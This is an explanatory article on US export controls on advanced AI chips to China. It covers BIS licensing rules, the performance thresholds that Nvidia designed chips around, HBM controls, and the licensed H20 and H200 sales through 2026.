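# US export controls on advanced AI chips to China and their extension to cloud computing

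## AI chips, computing power and how export controls work

The United States restricts exports to China of the chips that companies use to build and run advanced artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, introduced these restrictions in October 2022. It has rewritten them several times since, tightening some parts and loosening others. At first they covered goods: chips, the computers that contain them and the machines that make them. In November 2026 BIS also restricted foreign data centers from renting large amounts of these chips' computing power to Chinese companies.

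Chinese companies get computing power for AI, or compute, in four ways. They buy chips that the US government has licensed for sale, buy smuggled chips, buy Chinese-made chips, and rent time on chips abroad. A company that loses one source can turn to another, so the effect of restricting one depends on how available the others are.

### Why AI runs on GPUs

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters and adds up the results, many billions of times over. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a computer can do many of them at once. An ordinary processor has a few fast cores that work through instructions more or less in order. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw images, has thousands of small arithmetic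 units working in parallel. The American company Nvidia dominates the market for GPUs built for AI, and its H100, released in 2022, is a useful reference point for comparing chips.

Developers use these chips to train models and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. During training, the computer repeatedly runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions and adjusts every parameter slightly. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or about 6 × 10²⁴. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision typical of training, and in practice sustains perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, training the model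 would take around 500 years on one chip and under three weeks on 10,000.

Inference requires only about two operations per parameter for each token, which is little for one answer but adds up to a large amount of computing across millions of users. The distinction between training and inference has also blurred, because developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model makes many attempts at a problem and is trained to favor the successful ones. Generating those attempts is inference, so a chip that suits inference is also useful for training.

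A chip's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to its performance at inference, because memory often holds it back. To write one token, the chip has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, this takes about 21 milliseconds on an H100, which reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Operators make better use of the chip by serving many users with each pass through the parameters, but every conversation also needs its own memory, which limits how many they can serve at once. Chipmakers therefore mount fast stacked memory, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside the processor. BIS placed HBM under export controls in December 2024. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a commentary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes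 this step as closing off potential loopholes. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit within US export limits, is appealing because its memory is faster than the H100's, even though its arithmetic is far slower.

Training also depends on the speed of the links between chips. Groups of chips process separate portions of the data, calculate how the parameters should change, and then have to combine their results before the next round. For the same 70-billion-parameter model, each round can require exchanging well over 100 billion bytes, and slow links leave expensive processors idle. Ten thousand chips scattered across small sites are therefore less useful for training than the same number in one well-connected building.

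### How a US export control works

A US export control usually requires exporters to get a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets these requirements in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

In its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, BIS claims authority over every item located in the United States, American-made items anywhere in the world, and foreign-made goods in which controlled American content exceeds a set share of the value. That share is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for the most heavily embargoed ones, but for some sensitive items any amount is enough. A chip remains subject to the regulations when it changes hands. Sending it out of the United States is an export, sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and changing its user or use within one foreign country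 is an in-country transfer. A shipment that only passes through a country counts as an export to its final destination.

These definitions also cover some releases of technical knowledge and source code to foreigners. They do not mention customers who run programs over a network on a chip that stays where it is. BIS addressed such customers directly only in its remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026).

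Suppose a distributor in Singapore wants to sell a server full of H100s to a company in Shanghai. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* sets out the facts the distributor has to establish.

Sellers classify a product using the Commerce Control List, where each type of controlled good has a classification number. Since October 2022, advanced AI chips have been listed under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses numerical measures of performance to define which chips and computers these entries cover. Sellers may classify goods themselves or ask BIS to do it, but if they misclassify a good by honest mistake, they still need any license it requires. Goods under BIS's authority that are not on the list fall into a catch-all class, EAR99, and usually need no license unless the buyer, the use or an embargo makes one necessary.

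License requirements depend partly on a chip's destination, and BIS sorts countries into groups. The most important group for AI chips is Country Group D:5, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, defines as the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, which for export control purposes includes Hong Kong. BIS names Macau separately. The October 2022 chip controls applied to China, and BIS (2023) extended them to the rest of D:5 and to many countries in groups D:1 and D:4. BIS also requires a license for deliveries elsewhere if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. A sale to a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore would therefore need a license, just as a sale to Shanghai would.

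The distributor checks the buyer against several lists. The most important is the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that nobody may send controlled goods to without a license. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments decides who goes on it. BIS also uses the list to pressure governments that block inspections. Under a policy announced in BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a company whose government stalls an inspection for 60 days goes on a warning list. A further 60-day process can then move it to the Entity List.

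A listed company can get around the list by buying through a subsidiary that is not on it. BIS wrote a rule to cover companies at least half owned by listed organizations, but BIS (2025) suspended it for a year. The suspension was set to end on November 9, 2026, unless BIS extended it. This gap matters less for AI chips because the headquarters test already covers most subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

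Some uses of an item trigger a license requirement of their own, called an end-use control. Since October 2022, for example, sellers have needed a license to supply certain items for a supercomputer in China. These controls generally depend on what the seller knows. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the item will be put to a restricted use, so a seller cannot safely ignore warning signs.

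If any of these answers creates a license requirement, the distributor looks for a license exception, which is a standing permission for certain transactions. If none fits, it applies to BIS for a license. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy BIS has set in advance. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve; case-by-case review has no such default. In October 2022, BIS chose a presumption of denial for AI chips going to China. In 2025, the government stopped sales of the H20 and then allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved certain chips to case-by-case review.

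Outsiders see little of the licensing process. When a commenter asked for fuller statistics on pending, refused and conditional licenses, BIS replied that the law requires it to withhold certain categories of information unless releasing them is in the national interest. Much of the public evidence on licensed sales therefore comes from companies and journalists.

### Chips from foreign factories

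The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Many of these chips never pass through the United States, and a Chinese company could in principle design its own chip and have TSMC make it. BIS controls such chips through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made AI chip is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on American tools, and chip designers depend on American software, so the rule covers nearly all leading-edge production outside China. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added similar provisions for foreign-made chipmaking equipment.

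BIS also controls chip designs. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to send an advanced chip design out of China if a company headquartered there had developed it using certain software under US control. A factory that accepts such a design without a license may do nothing further with it. BIS justified the rule by citing earlier cases in which chips by Chinese designers had ended up supporting the Chinese military.

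Chip factories cannot always tell what a customer's chip is for. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave them and packaging companies additional procedures for finding out. They must now presume that certain advanced chips from designers without approved or authorized status are restricted data-center chips, unless they can show otherwise in one of the ways BIS allows.

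BIS can restrict what people do as well as what goods are exported. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a license to support the production of advanced chips in China, even when the equipment involved is foreign and outside the EAR.

### What the government wanted in October 2022

The US government justified the first controls mainly on military grounds. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to improve autonomous systems for tasks such as radar jamming, and to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones. It also cited AI surveillance of Chinese citizens "without regard for basic human rights". Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said in the press release that his "north star" was to keep sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services".

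Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader goal. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies, but for foundational ones such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He also called export controls a potential "strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries, citing the measures against Russia. The law firm Covington's summary, *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), treats the speech as a preview of the October rules.

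A slower Chinese chatbot would count as success if the aim is to keep a technological lead, but it would be little evidence that the controls had weakened the Chinese military. BIS linked the two aims by citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which in its view makes it hard to tell civilian buyers from military ones. That is a reason to control sales to everyone, and the presumption of denial did cover ordinary commercial buyers of AI chips as well as military suppliers. In practice, the October 2022 controls were closer to Sullivan's broad aim than their military justification suggests.

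BIS issued the controls as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. It defended the haste by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. A year later, BIS wrote that it had tried not to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade. By then, a member of Congress had passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American goods that the rules kept out.

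### Main steps, October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | BIS announces controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China | BIS |
| November 17, 2023 | Revised chip definitions and wider country coverage take effect | BIS |
| December 2024 | BIS adds direct product rules and brings HBM under control | Squire Patton Boggs |
| January 15, 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | BIS |
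| January 16, 2025 | BIS publishes due diligence procedures for chip factories and packagers | BIS |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts H20 sales to China | Becher |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| July 2025 | The administration allows H20 sales to resume | Becher |
| August 2025 | The administration announces a 15 percent fee on these sales | Becher |
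| November 2025 | BIS suspends its rule on companies that listed organizations own | BIS |
| January 15, 2026 | BIS publishes the move to case-by-case review for certain chips for China and Macau | BIS |
| November 19, 2026 | The remote access rule takes effect and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule | BIS |

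## How the rules decide which chips are restricted

Whether an AI chip needs a license for China depends mainly on a few numbers that its manufacturer publishes. Exporters compare these with thresholds in 3A090, the control list entry for advanced AI chips. BIS has rewritten the thresholds since October 2022, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just below them.

### The October 2022 test

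At first, BIS required a license only for chips that met both of two thresholds. A chip's connections to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting traffic in both directions but excluding connections to memory. Its processing score, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits, had to be at least 4,800. A chip reaches that score with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. AI chips can usually do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so the score is about the same at either length.

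These thresholds are close to the speeds of the A100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2020. According to Nvidia's specifications, the A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links to other GPUs carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The government had already told Nvidia by letter in August 2022 that it needed a license to sell the A100 and the newer H100 to China.

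Under this test, a chip could have any speed if its links were slow enough. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800, an A100 with its GPU links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's links cut from 900 to 400. Adding each chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the server brings the totals to 464 for the A800 and 528 for the H800, both under the limit of 600. Nvidia did not reduce the chips' speed at AI arithmetic, so it could legally export the H800 to China with a score more than three times the speed threshold.

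Sending one full set of adjustments for a 70-billion-parameter model (140 billion bytes) in one direction takes about 0.3 seconds over an H100's links and 0.7 seconds over an H800's slower links. Engineers can hide much of this delay by sending results while the chips are still calculating. The connections between servers, which are slower anyway, were unaffected. By October 2023, BIS had concluded that some chips outside its controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled chips.

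### Total processing performance and performance density

The October 2023 rule removed link speed, or transfer rate, from the test, as National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* (2023) explains. However, BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the transfer-rate parameter in 3A090, though the rule's thresholds contain no such parameter.

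BIS also replaced the old speed score with total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations. Exporters can therefore usually calculate TPP by multiplying the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. They add up the results for all the processing units on the chip, and if the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

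Commenters complained that the 2022 rule never defined an "operation", and BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. That rule used the bit length of the longest input or output. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits, so an exporter could arguably have counted the same operation at either length. The new rule uses only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication. Exporters must use the highest speed the manufacturer claims for ordinary "dense" calculations. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but BIS does not count those.

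The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. BIS counts only logic silicon made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced factories produce. If all silicon counted, a designer could lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon from an older factory.

A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any one row of this table.

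| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | At least 2,400 and below 4,800 | At least 1.6 and below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | At least 3.2 and below 5.92 |

For China, data center chips in the first two rows faced a presumption of denial. Those in the last two could qualify for a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter notified BIS, which then had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead without a license.

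BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Nvidia's L4, a small data center chip, has a TPP of about 1,940, well under 4,800, but three L4s together have more arithmetic speed than an A100. The L4's silicon measures only about 294 square millimeters, so its density is 6.6 and 3A090.a still covers it. The 5.92 threshold is the density of an 811-square-millimeter chip with a TPP of 4,800, and the A100 and H100 are both about that size. A smaller chip with the same density therefore also needs a license, unless its TPP is below 1,600.

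The rule is less strict for gaming chips. 3A090 does not apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if it is neither designed nor marketed for data centers. Above that threshold, exporters of such chips could use the notification procedure. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300. In December 2023, Nvidia released a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

### Where Nvidia's chips fall

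The figures below come from Nvidia's published specifications, except TPP and density, which are calculated using the BIS formulas. Link speeds exclude the ordinary connection to the server.

| Chip | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Performance density | GPU links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
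| H100 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The A800 and H800 both exceed 4,800, so the new rule required a license to sell them to China. The rule was due to take effect in November 2023, but within a week of announcing it, the government told Nvidia that the requirements applied to its data center chips immediately.

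Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16), just below the 2,400 threshold. Because its TPP is above 1,600, the density test also applies, and the H20 scores 2.9 against a threshold of 3.2. A chip of that speed needs at least 740 square millimeters of silicon to stay below 3.2. Nvidia therefore used as much advanced silicon as in an H100 for a chip deliberately limited to 15 percent of the H100's rated speed.

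Nvidia designed two smaller data center chips for China at the same time, each just under a different threshold. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,910 and a density of 3.1, below the limit of 3.2. The L2 is denser, but its TPP of about 1,540 is below the 1,600 threshold.

All these thresholds apply to one chip at a time. A server with eight H20s has a combined TPP of almost 19,000, more than an H100, but it is not restricted because none of its chips exceeds a threshold. By the same logic, a server that contains a restricted chip is restricted. One commenter asked BIS to exempt computers with a single 3A090 chip, but BIS refused because sellers could then avoid the controls by building chips into larger products. BIS later used TPP to measure total computing power in its November 2026 remote access rule, which set a limit of 12 million TPP.

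### Why the H20 is good at inference

Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 test measured how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20's links to other chips are as fast as the H100's, and its memory is faster and larger (96 gigabytes compared with the H100's 80).

The H20 can write an answer for one user about 20 percent faster than the H100, because memory speed limits this task and the H20's memory is faster. With a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, the H20 takes about 17.5 milliseconds per token, compared with 21 on the H100. It also has 26 gigabytes of memory left for users' conversations, compared with 10 on the H100.

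The H20's advantage shrinks as more people use the chip at once, because each user adds arithmetic. On these specifications, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 300 on the H100. Long conversations can help the H20 by filling the memory, which limits the number of users. The H20 is slower at processing long prompts, because a chip can process the words of a prompt in parallel, which makes arithmetic speed matter most. A 10,000-token prompt would take at least 0.7 seconds on an H100 and at least 4.7 seconds on an H20.

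Training depends even more on arithmetic. A run that takes 10,000 H100s just under three weeks would take 10,000 H20s about four months if both were kept equally busy. TPP therefore measures a chip's value for conventional training reasonably well, but not its value for inference. This weakness mattered more as developers moved toward reinforcement learning, which relies heavily on inference.

In April 2025 the government added a license requirement based on bandwidth, which it imposed by letter, leaving the thresholds in 3A090 unchanged. Nvidia told investors that it now needed a license to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Other companies received similar instructions. According to the Financial Times, Intel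 told Chinese customers that it would need a license for chips with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, input and output bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a total of at least 1,700. The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times Intel's reported memory threshold.

### Memory sold separately

BIS had already begun to control HBM itself. Chinese companies that design their own AI chips need it, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM, though China is building its own supply. In its December 2024 rule, BIS gave much the same military and surveillance reasons as in October 2022. It added that AI models and supercomputers that depend on HBM could support cyberattacks and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction.

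The rule added paragraph 3A090.c, which restricts memory stacks according to their bandwidth per unit of area. A stack needs a license for China if it exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. A typical stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, carries 819 gigabytes a second over roughly 120 square millimeters, or nearly 7 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. BIS set the threshold low enough to cover every kind of HBM then in production. It allowed an exception for some older memory below 3.3, under conditions meant to keep the stacks from being diverted.

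Exporters did not have to comply with the HBM controls until December 31, 2024, about four weeks after BIS issued them. That gave buyers some time to stock up, a risk BIS had cited in defending the speed of its October 2022 rule.

The new paragraph covers memory sold by itself. Once a manufacturer packages HBM with a processor, exporters classify the finished product by the processor's TPP and density. So from the end of 2024 until the April 2025 letter, a Chinese company could not buy HBM3 stacks without a license, but it could buy an H20 containing 96 gigabytes of the same memory.

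### The January 2026 ceilings

The January 2026 rule adds thresholds to determine how BIS reviews license applications for chips going to China or Macau, separate from the 3A090 thresholds that determine which chips need a license. An application can receive case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

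The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its TPP of about 15,800 is more than three times the 3A090.a threshold, so the chip still needs a license, but it is well below both new ceilings. The MI325X is much closer to them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, according to AMD's specifications. BIS seems to have set the ceilings just above the fastest chip it wanted to include.

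The ceilings exclude the main data center products in Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100 and H200, although the rule does not mention Blackwell by name. The B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes a second. It exceeds both ceilings, so applications to sell it remain under a presumption of denial. Because the ceilings are based on performance, they do not exclude every Blackwell chip. The RTX 5090, a gaming card from the same generation, is within both ceilings, with a TPP of about 6,700 and far slower memory than an H200.

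BIS defined memory bandwidth broadly, to include both memory in the same package as the processor, such as HBM, and separate memory chips, such as those on a graphics card. If the processor reaches some of its memory over a network, the manufacturer has to count that traffic as either memory bandwidth or link bandwidth. The choice matters because BIS capped memory bandwidth but only requires applicants to report link bandwidth. The H200 therefore has the full link bandwidth of 900 gigabytes a second, which Nvidia had reduced on the H800 to satisfy the first rule.

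### Designing to the threshold

Because the thresholds are published, companies can design chips that stay within them. Nvidia broke no rule by making the A800 or the H20, and a company that wants to keep a large market has good reason to offer the best chip the law allows. The government can respond by changing the threshold, but this takes time. The A800 was on sale for about a year before BIS restricted it. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around the limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day," but the H20 remained outside the controls for another 16 months.

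The fixed threshold of 4,800 becomes a problem as chips improve. It reflects the performance of the A100, a leading chip of 2020, and the B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024, has about seven times the A100's TPP. The government may want a fixed threshold for data center chips, because the gap between the best American chips and those that China can buy without a license then widens with each generation. But a rule aimed at supercomputers also gradually comes to cover gaming cards. BIS exempted chips outside data centers partly to prevent this, and asked the public how to refine the exemption. However, the exemption has the same fixed limit of 4,800, and the RTX 4090 was already above it.

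BIS has responded by repeatedly revising the rules. In 2023 it told commenters that it would review the controls regularly and that fixed parameters might need reevaluation. In April 2024 it corrected errors in the October 2023 rule, including a reference to the wrong paragraph. In January 2025 it added a note to 3A090.a, and four weeks later it corrected the license requirement in the same entry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

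Frequent revision makes the rules harder to follow. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the original controls, and that other companies would either break them unknowingly or give up legitimate sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation. The published text can also lag behind what BIS enforces. In August 2026 eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online edition of the list, still showed a worldwide license requirement for software used to develop or produce 3A090.a chips. The requirement was left over from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had said in May 2025 it would not enforce.

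Letters to individual companies are faster to issue than new rules and can take effect the same day. But competitors and the public may learn their contents only if a recipient discloses them, as Nvidia did with its letter about the H20.

The January 2026 rule makes it harder to design a chip to fit the export limits. BIS limited case-by-case review to products already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. It also based the amount of a product that a company may ship to China on the company's American sales of that product, so a chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero.

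## Licensed sales of the H20 and H200

The US government reopened sales of Nvidia's H20 to China and then allowed sales of the much faster H200. Far fewer chips reached Chinese buyers than BIS approved, partly because the Chinese government discouraged purchases and limited imports. In November 2026, Nvidia itself stopped selling the H200 to China.

### Stopping and restoring the H20

The government told Nvidia on April 9, 2025 that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, and five days later the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia had few other customers for the chip, so its stock of H20s and its commitments to suppliers lost most of their value. Nvidia warned investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion. The actual charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because Nvidia found other uses for some of the materials.

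Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect. It reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. AMD, which sold China a comparable chip called the MI308, expected charges of up to $800 million.

In July 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump. Days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade agreement over Chinese rare-earth magnets. BIS began issuing the licenses in August, after Huang met Trump again.

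The administration wanted 15 percent of the revenue from these sales in return. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. The legal basis was doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for processing license applications. Later in August, Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive the money but had published no regulation requiring the payment.

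The licensed sales produced little revenue to share. Nvidia sold no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter ended July 2025 and reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the next, when it had thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion. A 15 percent share of $50 million is $7.5 million. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that large orders had never materialized and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. AMD sold more, reporting about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025.

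### Why Beijing discouraged purchases

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced the reversal, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained "backdoors" for outside access or control. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China.

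Security concerns may have been real, but they don't fully explain the policy, because Chinese companies kept running large numbers of Nvidia chips they already owned. Beijing also wanted customers for its own chipmakers, and companies that could buy H20s freely had less reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips. Supply was also a worry because the April stop had shown that Washington could cut off a chip without notice, which made relying on the H20 risky for Chinese companies even when sales were legal.

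Lutnick probably made matters worse by saying on television in July that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting.

According to the same newspaper, Chinese regulators had also concluded that domestic chips matched the Nvidia products that the export rules then allowed. That was plausible for the H20 if they were judging arithmetic speed, though its memory was harder to match. It is much less plausible for the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, and this may be why Beijing eventually admitted some H200s. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, still thought the chips had come too late for Nvidia, because domestic suppliers had taken over the market as China sought semiconductor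 independence.

### The H200 and the 25 percent charge

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. In a social media post quoted by ArcaMax, he said that 25 percent would go to the United States.

This time the government collected its share as a tariff on imports, which avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the government can tax the chips if they enter the United States on their way to China. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200, but exempted chips for American data centers. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes routing the chips through the United States as a way to collect the money.

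The licensing rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published the next day does not mention the charge, but it gives exporters little choice but to ship the chips through the United States. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. An application from Nvidia to ship H200s directly from Taiwan to Shanghai would still face a presumption of denial. Exporters must also have the chips tested in the United States.

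### The conditions of the January 2026 rule

BIS will consider an application case by case only if the exporter certifies that it meets a list of conditions in addition to the performance ceilings. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

For each product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Every unit of a product has the same TPP, so the exporter may send China one chip for every two it has sold at home. American sales count from the product's launch to the date of the application. Nvidia could therefore count all its American H200 sales since 2024, but the allowance stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips.

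**No diversion of supply.** The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay existing or new American orders for any of its advanced chips. It must also certify that the exports will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. If applied strictly, this condition is demanding for chips not already in stock. TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so when its factories are full, a new batch of H200s for China is likely to displace chips an American customer wants. BIS asks for supporting data but gives no method for working out what a factory would otherwise have made. The condition covers only chip factory capacity, although the H200 and Blackwell also compete for HBM.

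Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale. It can test a sample from each shipment. BIS may disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

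**Screening of remote users.** Many likely buyers, such as Alibaba and Tencent, rent computing power to other companies. The exporter must obtain the buyer's procedures for checking its customers. It must also give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and of users elsewhere whose parent companies are based in those places. Organizations on the Entity List and military and intelligence users may not use the chips, directly or over a network.

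If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not share the parameters of models trained on the chips with users not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this requirement would stop such a company from publishing those models for anyone to download, as Alibaba has done with many of its models.

The screening is the hardest condition to enforce. A US laboratory can measure a chip's speed before export, but once the chip is in China, the buyer decides who uses it. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", though it would need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a data center there.

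The rule is also stricter about Chinese companies' foreign data centers than about their domestic ones. An application to send H200s to Tencent in Shenzhen can get case-by-case review, while one to send the same chips to a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore faces a presumption of denial.

### What BIS approved

Most of what the public knows about approvals comes from Congress. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved about a quarter of them, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for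 China* (2026) puts the approved total at 879,868. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and gives figures for four of the buyers.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
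| BYD | 4,000 | Under 1% |
| All others | about 608,000 | 69% |
| Total | 879,868 | 100% |

The total includes AMD chips as well as Nvidia's, so not all of the chips are H200s. If the 50 percent cap applied to all of them, Nvidia and AMD would have to sell about 1.76 million of the same products to American customers before they could ship the full amount.

All four named buyers are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though Inquisitr notes that the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses. The list mainly restricts defense contracts and does not by itself block an export license, and BIS uses its own definition of a military end user. The approvals therefore did not necessarily breach the January rule, but they are hard to reconcile with the concern about military-civil fusion that BIS cited in October 2022.

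The House Foreign Affairs Committee also says that Nvidia asked to use intermediaries, which the committee describes as "possible chip-smuggling fronts", to help with its sales. The request alone does not show that their use was approved.

### What reached China

Beijing's position on the H200 was unclear for months. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to let the chips in. Two weeks later, it reported that the government had approved a first batch for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. In February, Nvidia said it had earned no revenue from the H200 in China and did not know whether China would allow imports.

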